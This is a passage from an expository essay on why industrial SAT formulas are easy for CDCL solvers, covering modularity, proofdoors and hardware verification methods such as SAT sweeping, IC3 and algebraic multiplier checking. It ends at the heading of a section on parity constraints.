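Here m is the number of edges in the graph, e(C) is the number of edges inside C, and d(C) is the number of edge ends at variables in C. The squared term is the share of edges expected inside C if the edge ends were paired at random. Without it, putting all the variables into one community would always give the highest Q. The modularity of a graph is the largest Q that any division achieves.

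The clauses (a or b or c), (d or e or f) and (c or d) give two triangles joined by one edge. The graph has 7 edges and therefore 14 edge ends. If each triangle is a community, it contains 3 edges and 7 edge ends, so

Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36.

With all six variables in one community, Q would be 1 − 1 = 0.

In *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances*, Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues (2016) computed modularity for the 300 industrial formulas of the 2013 SAT Competition, which are grouped into 19 families. They left out one family of three formulas because of its extreme size. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so they used a fast approximate method, and the true values may be higher. They also weighted the edges so that every clause counts equally, which would lower the modularity of the example above to about 0.17.

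Most families of industrial formulas had a modularity of around 0.8. Formulas from equivalence checking averaged 0.86, and one family from bounded model checking averaged 0.97. In other kinds of network, values above 0.7 are rare. Random formulas with three literals per clause, at the ratio where they are hardest, had a modularity between 0.15 and 0.19. Modularity separates industrial from random formulas very well, and other researchers have found that it correlates with solving time.

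Solvers don't seem to simply deal with one community at a time. In the same study, Ansótegui and colleagues stopped the solver MiniSat after 100,000 conflicts and added the clauses it had learned to the formula. For a family of diagnosis problems, the modularity of the original division fell from 0.93 to 0.31, because many learned clauses linked variables from different communities. A new division of the enlarged formula had a modularity of 0.87, so the formula still had community structure, although the communities had changed during the search.

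But high modularity doesn't make a formula easy. The study's formulas based on the AES cipher scored 0.80, about the same as a typical industrial family, and cryptographic formulas are notoriously hard for CDCL. A hard formula can also be made modular by combining ten copies of it, each with its own variables. If each copy is a community, it contains a tenth of the edges and a tenth of the edge ends, so Q = 10 × (1/10 − 1/100) = 0.9. The combined formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is, and solving it is no easier. Mull and colleagues use a version of this trick to prove that SAT remains NP-hard for formulas with modularity above any threshold less than 1, and extend the result to several other measures of community structure.

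Such formulas may not occur in practice, so Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas that other researchers had designed to resemble industrial ones. The generator divides the variables into equal communities. It draws each clause's variables from a single community with probability p, and otherwise from communities that are all different. With c communities, the expected modularity is at least p − 1/c, so p = 0.95 and c = 20 give at least 0.9. Mull and colleagues proved that if the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables n, and the number of communities grows more slowly than n^(1/10), then almost all large unsatisfiable formulas of this kind have only exponentially long resolution refutations. CDCL therefore takes exponential time on them, however it chooses variables.

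The theorem doesn't cover formulas with many small communities. If each community has only about log n variables, then when n is large some community is almost certain to be unsatisfiable by itself, so the formula has a short refutation. In experiments, MiniSat's running time depended much more on community size than on formula size. With communities of about 270 variables, formulas with 165,000 variables took only about three times as long as formulas with 3,000.

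Modularity could also help in practice without removing exponential growth. Mull and colleagues point out that it might reduce the running time from 2^(n^(1/2)) to 2^(n^(1/4)). For n = 10,000, that would reduce 2^100 steps, which no computer could carry out, to 2^10, or about a thousand.

### Hierarchical community structure

Li and colleagues tried to repair the measure by repeatedly dividing communities into smaller ones until no further division raises the modularity. They expected industrial formulas to have this hierarchy because people tend to build systems from modules that contain smaller modules, and a formula that describes such a system should share that hierarchy. If they are right, industrial formulas are easy at least partly because of how people design things.

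They assembled 10,869 formulas in five classes, including verification, cryptographic and random formulas, and computed 49 features of each. Most of the features describe the hierarchy, such as the size of the smallest communities and the number of edges between communities at each level. A classifier trained on these features identified a formula's class with about 99% accuracy.

The second test was to predict how long a solver called MapleSAT would take. The researchers removed the formulas it solved almost instantly and those it could not solve in 5,000 seconds, which left 1,880. Their model accounted for about 83% of the variation in the logarithm of the solving time. When they trained it on each class separately, the figure was 74% for verification formulas but only 48% for cryptographic ones. Because they removed the formulas that timed out, the test provides little evidence about what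 separates the formulas MapleSAT could solve from those it could not solve in that time. The model's accuracy also did not come from the hierarchy alone, since the ratio of clauses to variables was among the most useful features.

Li and colleagues also generated artificial formulas in which they could change one feature at a time. Increasing the smallest communities from 15 variables to 20 raised the solving time from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000. Adding a fifth level to a hierarchy of four raised the time from 0.03 seconds to more than 5,000. The researchers warn, however, that their artificial formulas differ from real ones in several ways.

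The theory is less complete. Known proofs that a formula needs long refutations rely on expanders, which are graphs in which every group of up to half the points has many edges leading out of it. Li and colleagues proved that a formula with a sufficiently good hierarchy cannot contain a large expander, so the usual way of proving a formula hard does not work on it. This does not prove that the formula is easy. They could not derive a limit on the length of refutations, and they constructed hard formulas with good values for many of their features. They find it somewhat reassuring that these formulas are more contrived than the known counterexamples to plain modularity.

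They judged in 2021 that nobody had shown any measure to both correlate strongly with solving time and have rigorous theory behind it over a large fraction of industrial formulas. Backdoors and treewidth had theorems but predicted solving times poorly. Modularity and its hierarchical version predicted them better, but no theorem guaranteed that formulas scoring well on these measures are easy.

### Proofdoors, a candidate from 2026

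Mull and colleagues had suggested running solvers on industrial formulas of increasing size to find out whether CDCL avoids exponential growth in solving time or only postpones it. Ten years later, Zhang, Xia and colleagues did this for bounded model checking in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026). They generated 76,600 formulas, one for every number of steps from 1 to 100 in each of 766 problems from a hardware verification competition, and measured how solving time grew with the number of steps. It grew linearly for 333 problems, faster than linearly but polynomially for 268, and exponentially for 148. The remaining 17 fitted none of these patterns.

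So almost one in five of these hardware problems showed exponential growth, which qualifies premise 2. The share may be lower for solvers as engineers use them, because the researchers turned off preprocessing, simplification during the search and the deletion of learned clauses.

Treewidth can't explain the differences between these problems. A bounded model checking formula contains one copy of the circuit for each step, and neighbouring copies share only the variables for the circuit's stored state. An algorithm based on treewidth could process the copies in order, so its running time would grow linearly with the number of steps for all 766 problems, though the time per step could be enormous. Modularity doesn't explain them either, because it was high for both the linear and the exponential problems.

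Zhang and colleagues argue that a new measure, the proofdoor, does distinguish them. It builds on the interpolant, which is a summary of one part of an unsatisfiable formula. Let part A be (x or y) and (not x or y), and let part B be (z or not y) and (not z or not y). They share only the variable y. Part A implies y, and y contradicts part B, so the clause "y" is an interpolant. A solver that has derived this clause can finish the proof without using x or part A again.

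A proofdoor divides a formula into a sequence of chunks, with an interpolant after each chunk except the last. Each interpolant has to follow from the previous one and the current chunk, and has to contradict everything that comes later. Singh and colleagues prove that the formula then has a resolution refutation whose size is at most proportional to

n × k × c × 3^(w + s).

Here n is the number of variables, k the number of chunks, and c the largest number of clauses in any interpolant. Each chunk has pathwidth at most w, where pathwidth is like treewidth but measures the distance from a path instead of a tree. Each clause of an interpolant depends on at most s clauses of the previous interpolant. If w + s is at most log₂ n, the last factor is at most about n^1.6, so the refutation has polynomial length. They also prove that an idealised CDCL solver can find such a refutation in polynomial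 time.

Their main example is a formula stating that x + y and y + x give different results in floating-point arithmetic. The formula has large pathwidth but a small proofdoor, and therefore a short refutation. The choice of chunks matters because, for some arithmetic formulas, a poor division forces the interpolants to be exponentially large while a better one keeps them small.

In the experiments, the solver usually built up small proofdoors on the problems with linear growth. On those with exponential growth, the sampled proofdoors grew exponentially, and the solver typically did not derive them chunk by chunk. The researchers also scrambled formulas from the linear group by renaming and reordering variables, which changed the solver's initial variable order. The proofdoors became larger and the solver became slower. Scrambling doesn't affect treewidth or modularity, so neither measure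 can explain the slowdown. The experiment also suggests that these formulas are easy partly because of the order in which a tool writes them.

Proofdoors are the best candidate so far for a measure that is both correlative and rigorous, but it is too early to call them the accepted explanation. The experiments cover only bounded model checking and a simplified solver, and the theorem about efficient search applies to a solver that makes ideal choices. Vijay Ganesh is an author of both 2026 papers and the 2021 paper on hierarchical structure, so confirmation from another group would be valuable.

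### Why premise 4 has no direct test

Researchers do not agree on what makes industrial formulas easy, so they cannot settle whether queries about trained networks are easy for the same reason. At present, a favourable result would be informative only for measures such as strong backdoor size and treewidth, because theorems limit the solving time when these are small. Finding that both are large would prove little, since solvers handle many industrial formulas for which this is true.

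High modularity would be weak evidence that a formula is easy to solve, because many hard formulas are also highly modular. The correlation between modularity and solving time comes from existing SAT formulas, and there is no reason to assume that it holds for formulas or constraints derived from a network. Even in Li and colleagues' data, the predictions were much worse for cryptographic formulas than for verification formulas.

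Small proofdoors would be stronger evidence, but they may be hard to find. Singh and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a formula has a proofdoor within given limits, even when the chunks are supplied. Checking whether a network query is easy in this sense could therefore take as long as trying to solve it.

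## How chips are designed so that they can be verified

Li and colleagues suspected that industrial formulas inherit helpful structure from the way people build systems. In chip design, engineers make much of that structure explicit. Before a solver receives a formula, they have usually written down what the circuit should compute, where it can be divided, and which facts about it always hold. They use this knowledge to replace one hard question with many easier ones.

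### What designers supply besides the circuit

Engineers describe a circuit in a hardware description language such as SystemVerilog. This description is called RTL (register-transfer level). It lists the registers, which store values from one clock cycle to the next, and the logic that computes each register's next value. A synthesis tool then translates the RTL into gates.

RTL consists of modules that contain smaller modules. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes a processor core as four clusters, which respectively fetch instructions, schedule them, execute them and access memory. The execution cluster contains six units, including one for integers and one for floating-point numbers. A cluster is usually a few hundred thousand lines of SystemVerilog. Clusters are the smallest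 parts with clean, well-documented interfaces, so engineers can state what they assume about a cluster's neighbours and what the cluster must deliver to those neighbours.

Hierarchy can also help within a single arithmetic circuit. *Divider verification using symbolic computer algebra and ddco* (2023) describes an earlier method that used the known boundaries of each level in a divider to replace one proof about the whole divider with a separate proof for each level, but it still handled dividers only up to 21 bits.

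Engineers also write a reference model, a second description of the same function that is meant to be simple instead of fast. In *Automatic Formal Verification of Fused-Multiply-Add FPUs*, Jacobi, Weber and colleagues checked IBM's floating-point units against a simple model derived from the processor's architectural specification. Without such a model, engineers may have nothing to prove the circuit equal to. *Novel Paradigm in Formally Verifying Complex Algorithms* lists the lack of a usable C++ model among the obstacles to verifying graphics hardware.

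Register names usually survive synthesis in some recognisable form. Designers also write assertions into the RTL, such as "this queue never receives data when it is full". A simulator checks an assertion on each run, while a formal tool tries to prove it for all runs. After proving an assertion, the tool can assume it in later proofs.

### Equivalence checking with SAT sweeping

After synthesis, engineers need to check that the gates still do what the RTL describes. Register names make this much easier because they help pair each register in the RTL with one in the gate-level circuit. If paired registers start with equal values, and equal current values always lead to equal next values, the paired registers stay equal forever. The checker then only has to compare the logic between registers, which has no memory.

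The checker could give the solver one large formula stating that some pair of outputs differs. SAT sweeping instead starts with signals inside the two circuits. Take two versions of a 4-bit adder with inputs a0 to a3, b0 to b3 and an incoming carry. In column i, the first version computes a carry c and a sum bit s, and the second computes a carry d and a sum bit t:

- c(i+1) = (a(i) and b(i)) or (c(i) and (a(i) xor b(i))), and s(i) = (a(i) xor b(i)) xor c(i)
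- d(i+1) = (a(i) and b(i)) or (d(i) and (a(i) or b(i))), and t(i) = a(i) xor (b(i) xor d(i))

Here "xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and c0 and d0 are both the incoming carry.

The checker first simulates both adders on, say, 64 random inputs and records the 64 values of each signal. Signals with different records cannot be equal, so the checker groups only those with the same record, which might be. Here it groups c1 with d1, c2 with d2, and so on, and each s with its t.

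Next the checker works through the candidates from the inputs towards the outputs. It uses the solver to test whether c1 and d1 can differ. The terms (a0 xor b0) and (a0 or b0) differ only when a0 and b0 are both 1, but then (a0 and b0) already makes both carries 1. The solver therefore finds the formula unsatisfiable, and the checker merges the two signals by using c1 wherever the second adder used d1.

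Now c2 and d2 both depend on a1, b1 and the same signal c1. The checker can prove them equal by repeating the previous proof with new names, without using any information about a0, b0 or the incoming carry. After merging c2 and d2, the checker can prove c3 equal to d3 in the same way, and then c4 equal to d4. The sum bits s(i) and t(i) are also easy to prove equal, because they combine the same three signals in a different order.

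Each of these eight proofs involves three signals, which have eight combinations of values. That makes 64 cases in all, compared with 512 for the nine inputs together. The reduction is trivial for four-bit adders, but for 64-bit adders it is from 2^129 cases, or roughly 7 followed by 38 zeros, to 1,024. A solver doesn't check the cases one by one, and it might find the equal carries by itself while solving the large formula. Sweeping gives the solver equalities to try, so it doesn't have to find them by chance.

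The carries also give a small proofdoor. When the solver checks whether c4 and d4 can differ, the only fact it needs about the first two columns is that c2 equals d2, which takes just two clauses to write.

Random simulation can produce false candidates. A signal that is 1 only when all eight bits of a and b are 1 will probably be 0 in all 64 simulations, so the checker groups it with the constant 0. The solver then finds an input that makes the signal 1, and the checker simulates that input, which splits the group and may split others. If a query takes too long, the checker leaves the pair unmerged and moves on.

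Sweeping works well after synthesis because synthesis turns the RTL into a gate-level circuit through many small changes, most of which leave nearby signals unchanged. It has few signals to merge when two circuits compute the same function through different intermediate signals, as two multipliers with different designs can, or when two networks have no matching neurons.

Morini, Zorn and colleagues (2024) met this problem at Intel when they compared RTL with a C++ model, as described in *Achieving End-to-End Formal Verification of Large Floating-Point Dot Product Accumulate Systolic Designs*. Heavy optimisation had made matching internal signals unlikely, so they looked for looser relations, such as one product equalling another after a bit shift. The tool still could not settle a double-precision multiplication inside the design until they divided the proof into four steps that followed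 the multiplier's construction.

### Induction over clock cycles

Many properties concern a single circuit over time, for example that two devices never write to a shared wire at once. Bounded model checking covers only a fixed number of clock cycles. A tool can cover every cycle by induction, proving that the property holds at the start and that if it holds in one cycle, it holds in the next. The second proof needs only one copy of the circuit's logic, however long the circuit runs.

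Induction can fail even when the property is true. For example, a three-bit counter that starts at 0, adds 1 in each cycle and returns to 0 after 5 never reaches 7. But its register can hold 6, and from 6 the logic would produce 7. The induction fails because 6 satisfies "not 7" and its successor does not. The property alone does not exclude 6, although the counter never reaches it.

The invariant "the counter is at most 5" supplies the missing fact. It holds at the start, every cycle preserves it, and it implies that the counter is not 7. It is stronger than the original property but easier to prove, because the induction step also starts from a stronger assumption.

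Sometimes a tool can avoid finding an invariant by assuming the property for several consecutive cycles. Two are enough for this counter, since no value leads to 6. But a ten-bit counter might also return to 0 after 5, with the property that it never reaches 1,000. The tool would then have to assume the property for 995 consecutive cycles, because a shorter run could start at an unreachable value such as 6 or 7 and count up to 1,000. Proving the invariant "at most 5" would still require assuming it for only one cycle.

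### How IC3 finds an invariant

In 2011 Aaron Bradley published IC3, also called property-directed reachability (PDR), a method that builds invariants from many small SAT queries. It keeps one list of clauses for the states reachable within one cycle, another for two cycles, and so on. Every state reachable within that many cycles satisfies the list, but some unreachable states may satisfy it too.

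Write the three-bit counter's value as x2, x1, x0, where x2 stands for 4, x1 for 2 and x0 for 1. A run of IC3 could go like this:

1. IC3 looks for a state that leads to 7 and finds 6. The starting state 0 leads only to 1, so the counter cannot reach 6 within one cycle. IC3 could record a clause that excludes only 6, but it tries to exclude more, and finds that "not x2" also holds for one cycle.
2. For two cycles, "not x2" no longer works, because 3 leads to 4. IC3 finds 6 again and confirms that no state allowed by the one-cycle list leads to it. The clause (not x2 or not x1 or x0) excludes 6 alone. IC3 shortens it to (not x2 or not x1), which excludes both 6 and 7. It can't shorten it further without excluding 2 or 4, which the counter does reach.
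3. IC3 checks whether this clause still holds after another cycle. The clause allows the values 0 to 5, and none of them leads to 6 or 7. The lists for two and three cycles are now the same, so the clause is an invariant. It is another way of writing "at most 5".

No query contained more than one copy of the counter's logic. IC3 resembles clause learning because each failed attempt to reach a bad state yields a clause that rules out similar attempts. But for some circuits, every invariant written as a list of clauses is enormous, and IC3 can run until the engineer stops it.

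Some of the newest methods train a neural network to supply the missing statement. *Neural Model Checking*, by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, deals with properties about what a circuit eventually does. Proving them requires a quantity that never rises, and that drops at every step of a certain kind. Since the quantity cannot drop forever, such steps must eventually stop. A tiny network is trained on random runs of the circuit to compute this quantity, and a solver then checks the network against every possible step. Any counterexample is added to the training data. Errors during training don't make the proof unsound, because the proof is accepted only once the solver has verified the network. On 194 hardware problems, for time budgets under five hours, the method completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial tool.

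### Intel's Core i7 execution cluster

For the Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues at Intel made formal verification the main way of checking the whole execution cluster before manufacture, without relying on automatic methods of this kind. The cluster carries out more than 2,700 distinct microinstructions, the small operations that a processor breaks its instructions into, and runs two threads at once. The team still used simulation for early checks but dropped the usual random tests designed to cover every interesting scenario.

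The project took about twenty person-years. Five to eight people worked on it at any one time, about as many as on a testing team for such a cluster, or perhaps slightly more. The paper does not give run times directly, but a representative selection of the proofs ran every night and the complete set every week, using a fraction of the computation that simulation-based testing would have needed.

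The main tool was symbolic simulation, not a SAT solver. Symbolic simulation runs the circuit with variables instead of particular bits as inputs, so each wire carries a formula. The team stored these formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are graphs of yes/no choices that share repeated parts. Kaivola and colleagues mention SAT-based bounded model checking only as a very successful way of finding bugs in targeted areas. Their project is therefore much stronger evidence about what engineers can verify in chips than about SAT solvers. SAT has since become more prominent, and Giacobbe and colleagues call SAT-based methods the state of the art in model checking, partly because BDDs struggle with complex arithmetic.

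For each microinstruction, the team proved a statement of the form

assumptions about the circuit ⇒ result written back = specification(source data).

Much of the work on this part went into writing the more than 2,700 specifications. Existing manuals helped, but internal operations often had no precise documentation, and engineers had to find out which results the hardware could leave undefined. They then verified most microinstructions by direct symbolic simulation. For addition they had to split the proof into cases, and for multiplication and division they needed a sequence of smaller proofs.

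The assumptions needed proofs too. The team derived the ones about the cluster's own control logic from an invariant written by hand, which had roughly 800 parts. It was this large partly because the chip switches off the clock in idle sections to save power, so the team had to state facts that would otherwise follow automatically. Kaivola and colleagues call finding such invariants "something of a black art".

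Other assumptions concerned the rest of the processor. The team turned each of them into a check that ran during simulations of the full chip, and these checks exposed many assumptions that were wrong or too strict. A proof about one module depends on its assumptions about the others, and here the evidence for those assumptions came from testing.

Three bugs reached the first silicon, the lowest number for any cluster. Full-chip simulation had caught two more that the proofs missed. Three of the five came from incorrect specifications and two from proofs that the team had not finished in time. In one case, the cluster exactly followed the protocol agreed with the memory cluster, but the protocol produced the wrong kind of error signal, so no solver could have found the bug by comparing the circuit with the protocol.

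### A floating-point divider in 7.5 hours

Chip makers have a strong incentive to verify division, because the faulty divider in Intel's Pentium cost the company $475 million (Pouarz and Agrawal, 2017, *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*). Pouarz and Agrawal estimate that simulating every pair of 16-bit inputs to one operation would take 150 days of processor time. At the same rate, simulating every pair of 32-bit inputs would take well over a billion years.

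In 2023 engineers reported a proof that a divider for double-precision (64-bit) numbers was correct. They split the problem into parts, and the proof took 7.5 hours.

A simple binary divider shows why division into parts is possible. It works like long division by hand. To divide 13 by 3, it tries to subtract 3 × 8, then 3 × 4, then 3 × 2 and finally 3 × 1, and records a 1 whenever the subtraction leaves no negative number. Only 3 × 4 fits, so the quotient is 4 and the remainder is 1. After each round, two facts hold:

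- 13 = 3 × (quotient so far) + remainder
- the remainder is less than 3 × (the power of two just tried)

After the first round, the quotient is 0 and the remainder is 13, which is less than 24. After the second, the quotient is 4 and the remainder is 1, which is less than 12. One can prove, for all numbers within the circuit's range, that if both facts hold before a round, they hold after it. At the end, the power of two is 1, so the remainder is less than 3 and the quotient is correct. The two facts are an invariant over rounds, and each proof covers only one round of the circuit.

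Real floating-point dividers use faster schemes and must also handle exponents, rounding and special values. Someone who understands the scheme must supply the corresponding facts. In *Formal Verification of Division and Square Root Implementations, an Oracle Report* (2016), Rager, Ebergen and colleagues used ACL2, a theorem prover, to verify Oracle's new division and square root circuits for 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Even addition can need human help. Pouarz and Agrawal proved simple operations such as conversions correct in minutes, but for double-precision addition they split an operand's values into three ranges, one containing only zero, infinity and "not a number".

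Such divisions into cases are normal practice, and *Equivalence Checking a Floating-point Unit against a High-level C Model (Extended Version)* (2016) notes that users often specify them by hand. The formulas that reach a solver are often those left after an engineer has found a good way to divide the problem. This affects how to read premise 2, because a solver's record on industrial instances partly reflects the engineers' skill in posing them.

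### How far the design bends to the proof

Synthesis tools, which build the circuit, can make verification easier by recording their changes for the equivalence checker. Synopsys sells a pair of tools that work this way. The record lists, for example, which registers the synthesis tool renamed, duplicated or merged. The checker uses these entries to find matching signals, which makes the proof easier to find, but it still has to prove that the circuits agree.

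Other ways of helping the checker limit how far the circuit can be optimised. Suppose a design stores a and b in two registers and then computes (a and b). A synthesis tool may instead compute (a and b) first and store the result in a single register. The output is the same in every cycle if the initial values agree, but the two old registers no longer have counterparts in the new circuit. The checker must also establish that the new register always equals the "and" of the old ones. It can easily handle one such change, but after thousands of them, combined with other optimisations, it may find very little to match.

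Engineers can restrict changes of this kind to a few modules, prevent the tool from optimising across module boundaries, or save an intermediate version and check each stage separately. The first two options may make the chip slightly larger or slower, but they preserve the matching signals that the checker uses.

Yet chip makers don't always make that trade. At Intel, according to Kaivola and colleagues, formal verification often had little influence on design style or decisions. Designers used what they knew about their RTL's operating conditions to optimise it so heavily that it was often "almost wrong". The verifiers adapted their proofs to the circuit they received.

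Designers sometimes revise a circuit until the solver can check it, as Lipton suggests, but at Intel the verifiers mostly changed what they asked the solver to check. The modules and interfaces also served other purposes, such as letting more than 500 engineers work on one processor and reuse parts of earlier ones. So a system can be verifiable without being designed for verification, provided that somebody understands how it works and can write that down. Intel's team drew on its designers' insights and on more than a decade of earlier proofs.

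### Where formal verification stops

The Core i7 proofs covered one cluster. To check the whole processor, Intel still simulated it, at two or three clock cycles per second. The finished chip ran at 2.66 billion cycles per second, so a single simulation would have needed more than 25 years to cover one second of its operation. Intel's simulations on a large server farm before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes of the chip's running time in total. Engineers then spent further months testing the manufactured chips, partly because physical effects can make a real circuit behave differently from its logical description.

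Giacobbe and colleagues write that verifying even a single small module can take days or may never finish, and that engineers often settle for bounded model checking instead. Verification as a whole, including testing, takes 60% of the time in the median custom chip project.

It is also hard to predict which tool will succeed. *Verifying Non-friendly Formal Verification Designs* (2024) compared several on the same circuits with a 24-hour limit. For dividers of less than 8 bits, checking properties of the RTL was faster than proving it equivalent to a high-level model, but the running time of property checking grew much faster with width. On a 64-bit error-correction circuit, CBMC, a tool for checking C programs, took about one second. The property checker took almost four and a half hours, and the commercial equivalence checker reached the time limit. After a timeout, engineers can change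 the tool, the reference model or how they divide the proof, and they often need to try all three.

Barrett is more optimistic in *Formal Methods at Scale*, writing that solvers which handled toy problems twenty years earlier now allow "full verification of CPU cores". A core is only part of a modern processor, which combines several cores with shared caches and firmware, so his claim could be true even if whole chips are still simulated. He also describes a technique that finds bugs without a handwritten formal specification by looking for inconsistencies in how a core behaves. This takes far less work than writing 2,700 specifications, but it still requires some design parameters and a description of the core's instruction set.

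## Designed circuits that defeat solvers, and undesigned problems that do not

There are clear cases of solvers failing on carefully designed circuits and succeeding on problems that nobody designed. If design explains why industrial formulas are easy, both outcomes should be uncommon.

### Why two multipliers share few signals

Multipliers are among the most regular circuits on a chip. Beame and Liew (2017), in *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic*, describe several common designs as having two phases. In the first phase, every design uses one AND gate for each pair of input bits x(i) and y(j) to produce a partial product of weight 2^(i+j). A 64-bit multiplier has 4,096 partial products. The designs differ in the second phase, which adds the partial products. An array multiplier adds one row after another, as people do on paper. A Wallace tree adds groups of three rows in parallel,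 which is faster.

Suppose four partial products p, q, r and s have the same weight. One circuit adds p, q and r, producing a carry c1, and then adds s to the sum bit, producing a carry c2. Another circuit adds q, r and s first, producing d1, and then adds p, producing d2. Both end with the same sum bit, and c1 + c2 = d1 + d2. But the individual carries don't match. If only p and q are 1, then c1 is 1 and d1 is 0. If only q and r are 1, then c1 is 1 and d2 is 0. SAT sweeping merges signals that are always equal, so here it can merge only the final sum bit.

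The equation c1 + c2 = d1 + d2 is still true, but a SAT solver can only represent it as clauses. Two carries on each side require eight clauses, but 32 on each side require about 3.6 × 10^18 unless the solver introduces new variables. A proof might avoid equations like this, but it would need another way to relate the two circuits.

In practice, plain SAT solving fails on multiplication at small bit widths. According to Armin Biere's notes on a set of 2016 benchmarks, cited by Beame and Liew, no known technique could prove from the clauses alone that xy = yx or (xy)z = x(yz) for numbers of more than 16 bits. For x(y + z) = xy + xz, the limit was 12 bits. Progress since then has been poor. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (Liew, 2026) mentions an evaluation on multiplier benchmarks submitted to the 2025 SAT Competition, in which the modern solver Kissat did no better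 than the twenty-year-old MiniSat.

### Proofs that solvers miss and proofs that don't exist

In 2016 Biere conjectured that proving even xy = yx requires exponentially long resolution proofs. Beame and Liew disproved this by constructing proofs of polynomial length for array multipliers and some other designs. Their proofs cut the circuits into narrow strips of neighbouring columns and refute each strip separately. The length grows as n^6 log n for n-bit numbers, which is about 4 × 10^11 steps for 64 bits, ignoring constant factors. Liew reports that solvers did not find these proofs on standard multipliers, even with substantial guidance, and that the proofs would probably be too long to be useful.

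Singh and colleagues found that dividing a proof poorly makes interpolants enormous, and that applies to this formula. An engineer would naturally divide the proof at the boundary between modules, here the edge of one multiplier, but an interpolant there would have to describe exactly which outputs belong to which inputs. The short proof cuts across both multipliers instead.

For (xy)z = x(yz) no short resolution proof exists. Liew proved that any such proof for array or Wallace-tree multipliers has length at least

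2^(c × (n/log n)^(1/4)),

where c is some positive constant. The argument sets most bits of x and z to 0 and shows that the remaining formula contains a disguised matching puzzle, which asks for a way to pair off m + 1 points with m others. No pairing exists, and other researchers had already shown that resolution needs exponentially many steps to prove this for suitably connected sets of points. The bound therefore applies to every CDCL solver.

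The theorem describes how the minimum number of steps grows with n, though, and gives no useful bound for real processors. With n = 64 and c = 1, the formula gives a minimum of fewer than four steps. Liew acknowledges that the constants do not establish any concrete difficulty at this width. Where they can, developers of solvers for computer arithmetic avoid the problem by having their programs rewrite products into a standard order before translating them into clauses, so that the SAT solver does not have to prove these laws.

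### Verifying multipliers with algebra

The equation that was so long when written in clauses is a single line of algebra. An adder that takes p, q and r and produces the sum bit u and the carry c1 satisfies p + q + r = 2·c1 + u. If the next adder takes u and s, then u + s = 2·c2 + t. Adding the two equations cancels u and leaves p + q + r + s = 2·(c1 + c2) + t. In an array multiplier, multiplying each adder's equation by the adder's weight and adding the results cancels every internal signal. This leaves an equation in which the output equals the weighted sum of the partial products, which is x times y.

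A verification tool receives gates instead of adders, so it has more work. It translates "a and b" into the product ab and "not a" into 1 − a. It then starts from the equation that the outputs should satisfy and replaces each signal with the expression for its gate until only inputs are left. If everything cancels, the multiplier is correct. Beame and Liew cite an early algebraic method that verified 64-bit multipliers in under ten minutes and 128-bit ones in under two hours.

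Expressions can grow very large before their terms cancel. Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen (2026), in *Avoiding Big Integers*, note that intermediate results often contain millions of terms. A half adder, which adds two bits a and b, shows one cause. Its sum bit is a + b − 2ab and its carry is ab. The two are never both 1, so their product is always 0. A tool that identifies the half adder can delete this product immediately. If it works only with individual gates, it may first substitute large expressions into the product, and the resulting terms may not cancel until much later.

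In 2019 Daniela Kaufmann, Armin Biere and Manuel Kauers combined algebra with SAT solving to verify multipliers. Many fast multipliers end with an adder that computes carries in parallel, and its gates produce very large polynomials. Their tool replaces this adder with a simple one that passes carries from column to column. A SAT solver proves that the two adders agree, and algebra verifies the simplified multiplier one column at a time. Later versions no longer needed the SAT solver, because they gave negated signals their own variables.

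Hofstadler and colleagues use SAT differently. Their tool takes part of the circuit, generates valid combinations of values for its signals, and looks for a linear equation that every combination satisfies. A SAT solver then tries to prove the equation. If it finds a counterexample, the tool adds it to the data and looks for another equation. Earlier versions of this method could handle parts with more than 1,000 gates but became much slower beyond about 5,000. The tool now switches to ordinary substitution when linear equations take too long to find.

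### When optimisation erases the adders

These methods work best when the adders can still be identified. *Arisca* (Li, Li and Xu, 2026) explains that logic synthesis flattens the hierarchy, so tools first have to reconstruct the adders from the gates. Optimisation can make this impossible by sharing gates between adders or rearranging them.

Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *ReVEAL*, measured how much optimisation hinders verification of multipliers with 64 different architectures. They used two standard optimisation scripts and set limits of one hour and 8 gigabytes of memory. At 64 bits, AMulet, a successor of the 2019 tool, verified 3 of the 64 multipliers after one script and 8 after the other. A newer algebraic tool, which chooses the order of substitutions as it runs, verified 52 and 55.

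ReVEAL verified all of them, and 127 of 128 at twice the width. It uses a neural network to predict which architecture a multiplier had before optimisation, looks up an unoptimised multiplier of the same type that AMulet has already verified, and checks whether the optimised multiplier is equivalent to it. A wrong prediction makes verification slower but cannot lead to a false proof.

The equivalence checks are much easier than Biere's benchmarks suggest. With the right reference circuit, a SAT sweeping tool finished all 64 comparisons in an average of under nine seconds for either script, and Kissat finished them all in averages of 97 and 187 seconds. But when Chen and colleagues compared one multiplier with references that added the partial products differently, every check timed out. The optimised circuit still contained most of the structure a solver needs. The missing information was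 the choice of architecture from 64 templates, which takes six bits to specify.

### Hash functions

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of bits, and finding a message that produces a chosen string should be infeasible. Its designers want every output bit to depend on every input bit, and they want flipping one input bit to change about half the output bits. They use regular, modular circuits, so hash functions are as thoroughly designed as any arithmetic unit, but their design is meant to defeat analysis.

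MD4, an obsolete hash function from 1990, shows how the difficulty arises. It processes a block of sixteen 32-bit words in 48 steps, and each step mixes one word into one of four registers. The first 16 steps use each word once. Reversing only these steps is easy, because an attacker can choose almost any register values and calculate the word each step would need. The remaining steps use the same words in other orders, so a word chosen to satisfy one step usually gives the wrong result in another.

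Researchers invert MD4 with a SAT solver by translating its steps into clauses, fixing the output bits, and searching for a message that produces them. In 2007 a team inverted 39 of the 48 steps. In work published in 2024, Oleg Zaikin inverted 40 to 43 steps for the first time by splitting the formula into many subproblems before running the solver. Both attacks added a restriction, based on work by the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin, that holds some registers constant and greatly reduces the search. Without such a restriction, Zaikin inverted 28 of the 64 steps of MD5, a stronger function, and only for four particular outputs.

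### Parity constraints

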